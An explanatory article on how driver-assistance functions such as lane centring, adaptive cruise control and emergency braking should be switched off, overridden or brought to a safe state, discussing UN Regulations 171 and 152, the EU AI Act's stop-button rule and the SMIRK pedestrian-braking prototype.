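# Stop and override mechanisms in AI-driven driver assistance

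## What stopping a driver-assistance function means

Driver assistance is software that does part of the work of driving while a human driver stays in charge. On a motorway, it usually combines two functions. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, does nothing until a crash is about to happen, then brakes hard.

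Engineers grade such systems using SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International. A Level 1 system sustains either steering or speed control. A Level 2 system sustains both, but the driver still has to watch the road and do whatever the system does not. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules under which authorities approve Level 2 systems, leaves responsibility with the driver throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, and the driver may stop supervising only at these levels. Emergency braking fits the scale badly because it lasts only a moment, while the scale grades sustained control. The line between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for designing a stop, because below it an attentive driver is supposed to be available to take back control.

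A driver-assistance system combines sensors, software that turns their signals into objects and lane lines, software that picks a path and a speed, and actuators that steer and brake. Machine learning is most common in the software that interprets the sensor signals. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes a research prototype called SMIRK that brakes for pedestrians. Its radar detects objects on a collision course. When the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below four seconds, the software passes a camera image to a trained neural network, and the car brakes if the network finds a pedestrian. Manufacturers can also use learned models for more of the system, up to planning the path. In either case, nobody has written the network's behaviour line by line, so code review and code-coverage testing, two staples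 of automotive safety work, don't work as intended on it, as Borg and colleagues point out. This is a good reason to want a stop that works even when the network is wrong.

### Off, override and standstill

In a car, the term "kill switch" conflates three actions with different results: switching a driver-assistance function off, overriding it for a moment, and bringing the car to a standstill.

Switching off ends the assistance, and a car that was doing 120 km/h is still doing 120 km/h. An override gives the driver's own input priority for a while, after which the function may carry on as before. Pressing the accelerator is an override too, and it makes the car go faster. A standstill is a fact about the car's motion and leaves the state of the function open: in a traffic jam, adaptive cruise control can stop the car behind a lorry and remain active the whole time. (Remote disabling of cars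 and technology against drunk driving also go by the name "kill switch", but they are different things.)

Cutting all assistance at once can be dangerous in a bend. Suppose a car with lane centring active follows a motorway bend with a radius of 600 metres at 120 km/h, or 33 metres per second. Holding the curve takes a sideways acceleration of v²/r, about 1.9 m/s², which is well inside the 3 m/s² that UNECE sets as the normal ceiling for lane keeping in passenger cars. If a stop command removes all steering support and the wheels straighten, the car leaves the curve along a tangent and drifts roughly ½ × 1.9 × t² metres towards the outside in t seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the edge of the lane in just under one second. In a bend taken at the full 3 m/s², it does so in about three quarters of a second.

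This is a worst case, because a real steering wheel returns to centre gradually, and a driver with both hands on it will feel the change and keep the car on course. But the 2024 text allows five seconds without hands on the wheel before the system must prompt the driver to hold it again, so an approved system can be steering alone, within the rules, when it is cut off. Braking hard to a standstill instead would leave the car in a live lane, where following drivers would see it late.

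The danger is the time between the system giving up control and somebody else taking over. The system should therefore yield immediately when the driver turns the wheel to override it, but not when nobody is steering. The regulation accordingly requires the system to avoid a sudden loss of steering support, and to keep helping as far as it can, if it reaches one of its boundaries while the driver is not steering and a front tyre starts to cross the lane marking. After a detected failure, it must fade out its assistance gradually if that is safe. The car must remain controllable even when the driver switches the system off, with an allowance for the driver's reaction time.

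*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies arrange for machines to be stopped, takes the red button beside an escalator as its simplest case. Anyone may press it, and doing so is generally safe, but a needless stop can still injure riders. Perez treats the process plant, which has to be shut down in sequence, as a more complex case. A car in a bend is more like the plant, although most people picture the escalator button.

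### The modes of UN Regulation 171

UNECE defines the states needed to describe exactly what a stop changes. A function is either "off" or "on", and when on, it is either in "stand-by" or "active".

| Mode | Condition | Control output |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The system cannot assist | None |
| Stand-by, inactive | Switched on, but outside a system boundary or blocked by some other precondition | None |
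| Stand-by, passive | Switched on, within its boundaries, with nothing to prevent activation | None |
| Active | Within its boundaries and assisting the driver | Steering, speed or both |

Three of these four rows feel the same to the driver, who does the driving in all three. They differ in how the system can become active again. The system is off each time the driver starts the engine, and only a deliberate action by the driver can take it out of that state. No equally general rule covers stand-by. Manufacturers must prevent rapid fluctuation between stand-by and active, which implies that a system may move between the two by itself. A driver who mistakes stand-by for off may therefore feel the wheel begin to move again. The regulation also says that when the driver switches the system off, the car must not switch automatically to another sustained function, such as plain cruise control.

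This scheme does not cover emergency braking. A car with a Level 2 system must also have a separate emergency braking system under its own UN rules, and the Level 2 system, while active, may not suppress emergency braking.

The regulation defines driver override as any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes in the assistance through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering. The system may stay active during an override, provided the driver's input has priority. Each pedal and the steering wheel have their own detailed rules, based on the requirement that the driver must have a means to override or deactivate the system safely at any time.

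The regulation uses "shall" for requirements that a system must always meet, including in every relevant test, and "shall be designed to" for requirements that authorities can verify more readily by examining the design. Providing a means to override or deactivate the system is a "shall" requirement, while keeping the car controllable afterwards is a "shall be designed to" requirement. An assessor can therefore try the off switch directly, but has to judge the safety of what follows largely from the manufacturer's account of its design.

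The system can pass through all its modes on a short drive. When the driver starts the engine, the system is off. On the slip road she presses the button, but the camera finds no usable lane markings, so the system goes into stand-by and is inactive. On the main carriageway the markings are clear, and it becomes passive. Before it can become active, she must be in the driver's seat with her belt fastened, the system that monitors her attention and the car's other required safety systems must be working, and the driver-assistance system must have found no failure that affects its safe operation. The manufacturer may add conditions, and in this car it requires a second press of the button. When she presses it again, the system becomes active and steers the car.

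A little later she nudges the wheel to miss a pothole. This overrides the system but leaves it active. The system also stays active when traffic ahead stops and the car halts behind it. Then it starts raining heavily enough to exceed a system boundary. The system alerts her, ends its assistance in a controllable way and returns to stand-by, where it is inactive, while she steers. At her exit she presses the off button and drives home unassisted.

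The regulation has expanded since 2024, and the additions make the moment of stopping more important. A first series of amendments, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), allowed manoeuvres that the system starts itself and let some systems omit the request to put hands on the wheel. A second series followed in June 2026, along with a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, had described the new package in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) as allowing a Level 2 car to overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, hands-off on motorways and hands-on on every type of road.

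GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records an objection from Norway's delegate that such extensions may bring assistance too close to automated driving. The bend example gives some support to this concern, because a driver whose hands are in her lap needs part of that one second just to reach the wheel. In the same discussion, China's delegate asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before extending them. The chair of the drafting group answered that each series adds new uses and does not repair safety deficiencies, which does not really answer the question.

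A smaller proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) concerns the mode scheme and went forward for a vote in November 2026. It would require a system that exceeds a boundary to leave active mode, except during the response to a driver who has become unavailable. Without the exception, the rule could force a system to give up control of the car when nobody is there to take over.

### Where the "stop button" comes from, and whether it binds cars

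The general demand for a stop button comes from AI policy, not car regulation. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 AI experts, who published ethics guidelines in 2019 and the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI a year later. The list is a set of checklists that organisations can use to assess their own systems against the guidelines' seven requirements. The first requirement is human agency and oversight. A person may intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or hold a broader command that includes the power to deactivate it. One of the list's oversight questions concerns procedures for aborting an operation. Borg and colleagues, who applied the list to their prototype, SMIRK, acknowledge that it has no such procedure for its momentary decisions.

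The list is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 made the same idea law for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under paragraph 4(d) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under 4(e), they must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act thus distinguishes overriding a system from halting it, which the phrase "kill switch" does not. But as Perez complains, it does not define "safe state", and most of the difficulty in stopping a car in a bend is deciding which state is safe. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping.

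Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. The Act treats products differently depending on which section of its Annex I lists the law that governs them. Section B, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*, includes laws on civil aviation security and on vehicle type approval, which is the official approval a model needs before its maker may sell it. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them.

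The amendments of July 2026 kept that arrangement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote the relevant paragraph, Article 2(2). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the provisions that now apply are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws. Lawmakers also extended the sectoral route by moving machinery into Section B. In a recital, they describe Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act, and expect the sectoral laws to take up matching requirements "in due course".

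Article 14 may still reach cars through those amendments to other laws. The European Commission's *Article 109* adds a paragraph to the EU's vehicle safety regulation, 2019/2144. It requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it adopts certain implementing acts on AI systems that are safety components, which is a weaker duty than complying with them. The provision that Article 109 amends deals with automated vehicles, so the change mainly affects Level 3 and above. Article 107 adds a similar duty to the general type-approval regulation, 2018/858, which is more likely to bring Article 14 to driver assistance.

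Lane centring surely counts as a safety component, because it can put a car across a lane marking within a second of failing. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the term in 2026 to exclude AI that serves only convenience or user assistance without bearing on safety, and a manufacturer might like to describe lane centring that way. But the same amendment still covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Emergency braking qualifies more simply, because its purpose is to reduce a risk to people.

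The Commission's duties already apply because the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (ERTICO, *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, 2026). The high-risk requirements for products under Annex I start to apply on 2 August 2028, but Article 14 will not apply to cars until a vehicle law incorporates it. Until then, a manufacturer seeking approval under Regulation 171 must provide a means to override or deactivate the system safely at any time, and the AI Act's stop button is at most a guide to what vehicle law may later require.

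## Decide what a stop should do for each function

Even when a rule says the driver must be able to stop a system safely, the designer still has to work out what "safely" means for cruise control, steering and braking. The designer starts by listing what could happen if each function acts when it should not, stops when it should not, or continues after the driver has told it to stop. A designer who thinks of the stop as a kill switch will consider the third hazard but may miss the second, such as steering assistance cutting out and letting the car drift out of a bend.

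Safety experts address similar questions when they analyze emergency braking. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study of hazard analysis with ChatGPT, uses one such expert analysis as its baseline. The hazards in that analysis include no braking, too little or too much braking, and braking that lasts too long or ends too soon. The table applies the three questions to four functions and proposes a safe state for each.

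| Function | Acts when it should not | Stops when it should not | Fails to stop | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Accelerates towards slower traffic, or brakes on an empty road | Stops slowing the car as it closes on a queue | Drives the car forward while the driver brakes | No more drive; any braking eases off gradually, with an alert |
| Lane centring | Follows an old marking through roadworks | Lets the car drift out of a bend | Resists the driver's steering | Yields at once to a driver who steers; otherwise fades out, with an alert |
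| Automated lane change | Moves towards an occupied lane | Leaves the car across two lanes | Carries on although the new lane is no longer clear | The whole car inside one clear lane |
| Emergency braking | Brakes hard for nothing, and a car behind runs into it | Releases the brakes while a collision still threatens | Holds the brakes after the danger has passed | Before braking: no braking, and the driver knows the function is unavailable. During braking: full effect until the danger passes or the driver overrides |

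Some of these hazards are more serious than others. According to Borg and colleagues' summary, ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, combines how severe the harm would be, how likely the car is to be in the situation, and how well the driver could control it. Controllability matters most in choosing a stop, because stopping a function leaves the driver to handle the situation.

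Cancelling adaptive cruise control can be dangerous when the car is closing on a queue. In *Will it stop?*, Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) drove production cars towards a stationary target and compared the two functions that could brake for it. Adaptive cruise control slowed the car progressively over a wide range of conditions, while emergency braking mostly reacted when little time remained. A driver who cancels cruise control while approaching a queue therefore loses the early, gentle braking and is left with only late, abrupt emergency braking. For this reason, the table has cruise control ease off its braking instead of releasing it all at once.

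The lane change is a difficult case because the safe response to a stop command depends on how far across the car is. A car 1.8 metres wide moving between lanes 3.5 metres wide occupies both lanes for about half of its sideways travel. Ending the manoeuvre there would leave the car straddling the line, the worst place for it to be. If the car has not yet touched the line, the function should steer it back to the middle of the old lane. If the car has fully crossed, the function should usually finish the lane change. While the car is in both lanes, the function must move it into whichever lane is clear, unless the driver steers, which takes priority.

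*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, distinguishes two general responses to a problem. Fault tolerance keeps a basic function going, while a fail-safe state is safe but no longer useful. In its example, an autonomous car's object detector has become too uncertain to locate an obstacle, and the right response depends on how much time is left. If the last reliable distance was large enough for the car's speed, the car may disregard the uncertain detection for a while. Otherwise it should, for example, brake at once.

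### What carries over from an industrial machine

The long-established machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, summarizes. Category 0 removes power immediately, so the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. Category 1 slows the machine under control before removing power. Category 2 also slows it under control but leaves the power on. According to the robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026), an emergency stop generally has to be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents further hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill.

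A walking robot may fall over if cutting its power freezes it in mid-stride. The specification in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore defines a successful emergency stop by its result, a "stable balanced standstill". Simply shutting down the system is also inadequate for a moving car, which has far more energy than a walking robot. At 120 km/h, a 1,500-kilogram car has about 830 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and switching off its software removes none of it. Even with steady braking at 5 m/s², the car needs almost seven seconds and 111 metres to stop.

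For AI applications that need a high level of protection, Poretschkin and colleagues require a stop function whose properties come from ISO 10218-1, a safety standard for industrial robots. It must take priority over all other functions, shut down every threat from the parts it controls, and provide a way to control threats that the application creates. It must also stay in force until somebody resets it by explicit confirmation.

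A stop command should also take priority in a car, but only over the function the driver is stopping. The button that ends lane centring should not also disable emergency braking. A single button can reasonably stop everything on a factory floor, but in a car it would remove protection along with assistance.

The provision for shutting down every threat cannot be applied to a moving car, because the car still has kinetic energy after a stop is triggered. The provision for controlling threats must apply instead, so the brakes and ordinary power steering must still respond to the driver after any stop.

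A latch, which keeps a function stopped until someone resets it, suits some functions and harms others. The humanoid robot's safety logic latches after every stop, and the robot does not move again until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged it. Lane centring should also latch after the driver switches it off, because a steering wheel that starts moving again without warning is a hazard. For emergency braking, a latch prolongs a dangerous condition by leaving the car without the function. Emergency braking does nothing on almost every journey, so a driver who has switched it off gets no reminder that it is off until she needs it.

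Robot standards also allow an option between these extremes. *Physical AI* describes a monitored stop that halts a robot while a person is nearby and lets it resume automatically under defined conditions. Adaptive cruise control works similarly when it waits behind a lorry and then follows it.

ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for safeguarding, as *ARC-2* points out, and this principle applies in full to driver assistance. In the humanoid study, the main safeguard is a light curtain that halts the robot when someone crosses it, and the emergency stop supplements it. Similarly, a carmaker cannot excuse a perception system that detects nonexistent objects by saying that the driver can turn it off. Poretschkin and colleagues add that sudden shutdowns can themselves be risky, since a threat may persist because the system has become inactive,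 and they want users to be taught about this.

### SMIRK, a pedestrian brake without an abort procedure

The research prototype SMIRK shows how a team makes these choices for emergency braking, and where the reasoning can go wrong. It exists only in a simulator, and its first version is designed for ideal conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

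In 2021, Borg and colleagues assessed SMIRK against the EU's list as if a fictional supplier, Company X, were developing it for a carmaker. Because SMIRK brakes without anyone's approval and has no abort procedure, they concluded that Company X's developers needed proper training in oversight. Such training may improve the next version, but it does not help a driver whose car is already braking by mistake, for example for a traffic cone.

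Her protection is a supervisor called the safety cage, which can veto the network's verdict. Once the radar has triggered the camera check and the network has found a pedestrian, three steps remain:

1. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the detection and tries to rebuild it. It learned this from the training images, so it rebuilds familiar sights well and strange ones badly. If the error exceeds a threshold, the cage rejects the detection.
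2. A set of rules checks for physical nonsense, such as a flying pedestrian.
3. If the detection survives, the car brakes, in the first version always at full power.

The 2021 assessment gives two conflicting purposes for the cage. In one passage the cage mitigates the hazards of false negatives (missed pedestrians), and in a later one it reduces false positives (detections of pedestrians who are not there). Only the second can be right, because the cage can veto braking but never start it, so it cannot help a pedestrian the network has missed. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the cage is meant to minimise hazardous false positives.

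On about 158,000 simulated images covering distances up to 80 metres, which the developers had not used in training, the autoencoder cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. It discarded nine correct detections for every false one it removed. The system still met the developers' own limits, and each extra miss affects a single image from a camera that supplies ten per second.

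A single bad image would normally matter little, because the next one follows a tenth of a second later. But SMIRK applies the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so an object that the cage has rejected once stays rejected, whatever later images show. The latch used in factory stops is unsuitable here, because one mistaken veto could permanently cancel braking for a real person. SMIRK braked in all 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, but that is a small number. The autoencoder also ignores objects closer than 10 metres, where the team found it unreliable. At 70 km/h, the car covers that distance in half a second.

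The team accepted more missed pedestrians because its hazard workshop had judged a missed pedestrian more severe than braking for a pedestrian who isn't there, but easier to control, since the driver can still brake. The workshop rated the controllability of false braking very low because the driver "would have no chance to counteract the braking". The first judgement depends on the driver watching the road. The second applies to SMIRK, which has no controls for the driver, but not to emergency braking in general.

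### Whether the driver should be able to cancel emergency braking

UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in passenger cars and light vans, takes the opposite approach to SMIRK. According to its introduction, as reproduced on the industry site MarkLines, the driver can take control at any time through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor (a kick-down).

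The driver's override can shorten a false stop, but it comes too late to prevent one. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) summarises a proposal that would have the warning come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or only when braking starts if the system could not anticipate the collision in time. The proposal puts the braking demand at 5 m/s² or more. At 5 m/s², the car loses 18 km/h if the driver takes one second to realise the braking is false and react. After two seconds it has lost 36 km/h, and a following car that has not begun to brake is ten metres closer.

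It is reasonable to argue against any override, because the function exists for moments when the driver has failed to react, and her judgement in the next second may be no better. The software also receives the same signal whether she floors the accelerator on purpose or hits the wrong pedal. Steering is better evidence of intent, and it may also take the car around the obstacle.

Even so, the regulation's position is stronger. False braking is a hazard, and EU buyers cannot avoid it by choosing a car without the function. According to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), the function has been mandatory for newly registered cars since July 2024, and false interventions erode drivers' trust. A driver may also notice something the sensors miss, for instance that a pedestrian has seen the car and stepped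 back. Her override should end that braking event and leave the function switched on.

Manufacturers can reduce the need for an override by making automatic braking less violent. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes emergency braking systems of its time as tuned for extremely few false activations, even though they then miss more real dangers, because abrupt braking is frightening and can cause a collision from behind. It proposes braking earlier and limiting how suddenly the force builds up. False activations would then be milder, so designers could tune the system to miss fewer real dangers.

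The rules sensibly treat switching a function off differently from overriding it. A driver should be able to override a single event quickly, but losing the protection altogether should be difficult and temporary. Regulation 152 has provisions for reinstating emergency braking at a new engine start, which an industry delegate proposed to clarify in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2022). Some cars also lose emergency braking when the driver switches off electronic stability control, the system that counters skids. An April 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) would require at least two deliberate actions before that can happen.

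These rules may change soon. France submitted a paper on false activation and driver intervention in September 2025, and in March 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations endorsed a new working group on emergency braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A button, a pause or a machine that stops itself

A stop button lets a person who sees a danger end it, but only if that person presses it. Perez gives an example from February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked button beside them. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. If a button can go unused where the hazard is visible and anyone may press it, it is a weak defence against braking that lasts three seconds.

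Perez nevertheless argues for more power to stop machines, citing about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. He found no stop in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible in principle, incidents of physical harm mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, whereas incidents of informational and economic harm mostly lacked a legal or institutional element. Two language models coded the incidents, so the percentages are rough, but the finding about physical harms fits SMIRK, whose driver was entitled to intervene but had no means of doing so. Perez also finds that none of the forty governance instruments he examined fully sets out when operation may resume after a stop.

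Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, starts with how a function resumes after being stopped. One of his examples is the brake assistant in lorries. When cars joining a motorway cut in close ahead, the assistant brakes when the driver does not want it to, so some drivers switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann would add an intervention button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it turns back on and signals that it has done so. He also observes that people avoid emergency stops when restarting is burdensome, and prefer to let the process run or find a workaround. People might therefore use an easily reversed pause in situations where they would avoid such a stop.

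Under the 2014 EUR-Lex text of UN Regulation 131, the counterpart for lorries and buses, false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. Herrmann also concludes that if drivers press the button at every slip road, the manufacturer should change the system rather than rely on the button.

His argument is conceptual, and he acknowledges that no empirical study has yet derived the requirements for such controls. A pause that ends by itself suits emergency braking, because the function goes back to monitoring and doesn't affect the car's motion unless a collision threatens. It suits lane centring less well, because the system would start applying steering torque again while the driver believes she alone is steering. Lane centring should resume only when she asks for it, or at least only after she confirms that she is ready.

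When a wrong decision takes effect in under a second, a button or a pause is too slow, which is the argument for letting the machine stop itself first. SMIRK's cage does this by not acting on an image it does not recognise. *ARC-2* proposes a sequence for AI-controlled machines in general: fall back to a reduced mode, make a controlled stop if a human cannot take over within the time allowed, and cut power immediately only if the machine breaches a hard safety limit.

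In the 2021 assessment, SMIRK's fallback when the cage rejects an image is to request a handover to the driver. This is a weak point because the driver is already driving when emergency braking is needed, so the handover amounts to a decision not to brake and leaves the driver less than four seconds to do so. *Physical AI* states that an alert alone does not establish safety, and that a robot needs a safe way to wait if help may arrive too late. A car closing on a pedestrian has no safe way to wait. When the cage is unsure and the radar still indicates an imminent collision, moderate braking would be a better default than none, since it gives the driver more time and does less harm than a full emergency stop if the pedestrian turns out to be a cone.

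## Design the controls the driver uses to stop or override

A driver can intervene in a Level 2 system with the pedals, the steering wheel or a switch. In an emergency she will most likely brake or steer, because she has done both thousands of times. The switch is for when she has more time. Drivers also use the pedals and the wheel for small corrections, so the software has to determine from a single input whether she wants to avoid a pothole or end the assistance.

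Paragraph 5.5.3 of UN Regulation 171 contains the rules and has more than one version. UNECE's original text entered into force on 22 September 2024. A first series of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no country applying the regulation objected (United Nations, 2025). The amended text, published the same day in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), keeps most of the paragraph but rewrites the rule on braking.

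According to GlobalAutoRegs, the second series mainly concerns other things, including stricter driver monitoring. None of the late corrections GlobalAutoRegs lists changes paragraph 5.5.3, but one sets 1 September 2029 as a date for the non-acceptance of type approvals. A car designed now will therefore probably have to meet the second series while it is still on sale, and its maker should check the final wording before settling the brake logic.

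Under both the original text and the first series, the system is off at every new start, and the driver can switch it off at any time. An automatic engine stop and restart at a red light does not count as a new start. If the driver switches off a single feature, such as automated lane changes, only that feature has to turn off.

The table proposes what each control should do. In several places it is stricter than the regulation, for reasons that follow.

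| Control | Cancels | Leaves running | Assistance resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Speed control | Lane centring, braking to keep a safe gap, emergency braking | When the driver presses "resume" |
| Accelerator | Speed control, including its gentle braking, while pressed | Lane centring, emergency braking | When she releases the pedal |
| Steering wheel, small correction | Nothing, but the system gives way | Everything | Without a break |
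| Steering wheel, full override | Lane centring and any lane change in progress | Gap keeping, without acceleration | When she confirms |
| Gear selector, moved to neutral | Speed control | Lane centring, emergency braking | When she selects a gear and presses "resume" |
| Off button | All sustained assistance, with steering fading out if nobody holds the wheel | Emergency braking, ordinary brakes and power steering | When she deliberately switches it on again |

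The gear selector is in the table because UNECE's definition of an override includes the transmission, although paragraph 5.5.3 has no specific rule for it. Shifting to neutral disconnects the motor from the wheels, so speed control can't hold a speed. It doesn't affect the steering, and a driver who accidentally knocks the selector into neutral in a bend still needs the car to stay in its lane.

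### The brake

Under the original text, the brake overrides speed control when the driver brakes harder than the system is already braking. Speed control then stays off until the driver takes a separate action. This is similar to ordinary cruise control, which drivers have learned to end by touching the brake. In an adaptive cruise control that Jaguar describes, pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button disengages the function but keeps the set speed in memory.

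Because the rule compares the driver's braking with the system's own, a driver can brake without overriding the system. If the car is already slowing at 2 m/s² and she presses the pedal just enough for 1.5 m/s², her press does not count as an override. When the traffic ahead clears, the car may speed up again, although she remembers having braked. A manufacturer can avoid this by treating any definite press of the pedal as an override, which the regulation does not forbid.

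The first series of amendments allows the system to resume speed control without any action from the driver after she releases the brake pedal, if her braking reduced the speed by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds. The system may then accelerate up to its current maximum speed, as long as the acceleration builds gradually and she can control it.

Slowing by 30 km/h in two seconds takes an average deceleration of 4.2 m/s², which is hard braking. A driver who brakes firmly at 3 m/s² loses less than 22 km/h in that time. Elsewhere in the regulation, a collision risk counts as imminent when avoiding the collision would take a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², so the limit is not far below emergency braking. Nearly all everyday braking therefore falls within the exception, and a driver can no longer assume that touching the brake turns off speed control until she reactivates it.

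Suppose the driver sees something in the road that the camera has missed. She brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds, slowing from 120 km/h to 98 km/h, then lifts her foot off the brake to get a better look. The car keeps slowing under the original rule, but under the amended rule it may start to accelerate towards the object.

There is still a decent case for the change. In dense traffic, drivers often brake lightly to let someone in or leave more room, and pressing "resume" each time is tedious. Herrmann's observation that people avoid a stop when restarting is burdensome applies here too. A driver who knows she will have to set everything up again may wait and hope the system brakes by itself.

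Under the amendment, even after harder braking, the system may keep slowing the car to avoid getting too close to other road users while it waits for the driver's permission to speed up. A better compromise would be to use the same arrangement after light braking. The driver would keep all of the protection against running into a queue, and the car would never accelerate against a decision she had just made. The amended rule uses the word "may", so manufacturers are free to build it this way. The driver would have to make one more button press when the road clears, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

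Braking should not switch off lane centring. The rule on the brake covers only speed control. A driver can brake in a bend with her hands in her lap, and if the pedal also removed the steering support, the car could reach the edge of its lane in about a second, as the earlier calculation showed.

### The accelerator

The driver overrides speed control by pressing the accelerator for more acceleration than the system is providing, and the system has to resume when she releases the pedal. Carmakers have long designed it this way. Renault's *Stop and Go Adaptive Cruise Control* describes the car returning to the chosen speed and distance on release, and Jaguar's function does the same. Resuming automatically is easier to justify here than after braking, because the car usually slows when the driver lifts her foot.

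When the driver releases the accelerator after overriding the system, the speed it returns to may surprise her. Under the regulation, the system resumes on the basis of its "current maximum speed", which depends on the speed she set and the speed limit it has detected. If it has mistaken a slip road's speed limit for the main road's, releasing the accelerator after an overtake could slow the car much more than she expects, with another vehicle close behind.

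A foot resting on the accelerator is a bigger problem, because light pressure can switch off the gap keeping without the driver intending it. According to an older BMW X5 handbook on ManualsLib, the system does not brake automatically while the driver presses the accelerator, and the distance bars in the display go out until she fully releases the pedal. Jaguar shows "CRUISE OVERRIDE". Both designs rightly let the driver override the system, but a designer could make it ignore very small pedal movements, or sound a warning when the car closes on traffic while the pedal is cancelling its braking. Emergency braking should remain available either way.

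Pressing the accelerator can also end steering assistance. A system may not assist above the highest speed limit in the country where the car is driving. If that limit is 130 km/h and the driver accelerates to 140 to pass a lorry, lane centring has to end as well as speed control. UNECE requires the car to stay controllable when this happens. For example, the system should not stop steering while the driver's hands are off the wheel. It makes sense to alert the driver before she reaches the limit and to stop steering only once her hands are on the wheel.

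In Renault's system, the indicator also acts as an override, though few people would think of it as one. Switching it on to overtake temporarily cancels the safe-distance control, so the car can accelerate before it leaves its lane. This helps a driver who is about to pull out. But if she signals and then finds the next lane occupied, she is still behind the slower vehicle, possibly with a smaller gap than before. The system should therefore restore the distance control promptly if she doesn't move over.

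### Starting again from a standstill

In a queue, Renault's system lets the car set off by itself if the stop lasts no more than about three seconds. After a longer stop, the driver has to press the accelerator or the resume button. The time limit is a rough proxy for whether she is still watching, which a camera that monitors her eyes could measure more directly.

The November 2024 draft of *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), from the European consumer crash-testing programme Euro NCAP, gives automatic resumption one of the 15 points for adaptive cruise control. The regulation makes two exceptions that a designer should build in from the beginning. Holding the car still with the foot brake or the parking brake overrides speed control. If emergency braking brought the car to a standstill, speed control must not resume without an action by the driver. After emergency braking, a person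 may be lying in front of the car where the sensors cannot see.

Some older designs had the opposite problem. Jaguar's function switched itself off below 30 km/h, slowly released any braking it had applied, sounded a warning and displayed "DRIVER INTERVENE". The slow release helped, but the driver still had to finish the stop when the queue was closest.

### How hard the driver should have to steer

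The force needed to override the steering must not exceed 50 newtons, in both the original text and the first series. That is roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag hung from the rim. Torque is force times radius, so on a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres it comes to

50 N × 0.19 m = 9.5 N·m.

Ordinary steering on a motorway typically takes two or three newton-metres, so overriding a system set at the 50-newton legal limit would take three or four times the usual effort. The limit is based on a hand on the rim, and a driver who pulls at a spoke, 0.10 metres from the centre, would need 95 newtons to produce the same torque. The regulation sets no minimum, so a manufacturer could choose a threshold of one newton-metre and still comply.

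Such a low threshold would cause accidental cancellations. A driver who lets one arm hang from the side of the wheel with a weight of 15 newtons applies almost 2.9 N·m without meaning to steer. A knee against the rim or a rut that pulls on the front wheels could have a similar effect. If lane centring ends each time, the driver gets repeated alerts, and if she takes no notice of one while her hands are in her lap, the car could drift out of the bend.

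If the override threshold is high, the driver has to push against the system's motor, and the car turns less than she wants until the motor stops resisting. The sudden drop in resistance can be worse. Suppose she is steering left to avoid a cyclist on her right, pushing with 8 N·m, when the motor stops resisting. The wheel now needs only 2 or 3 N·m, and before she can relax her arms it turns further than she intended, perhaps sending her towards a car in the next lane.

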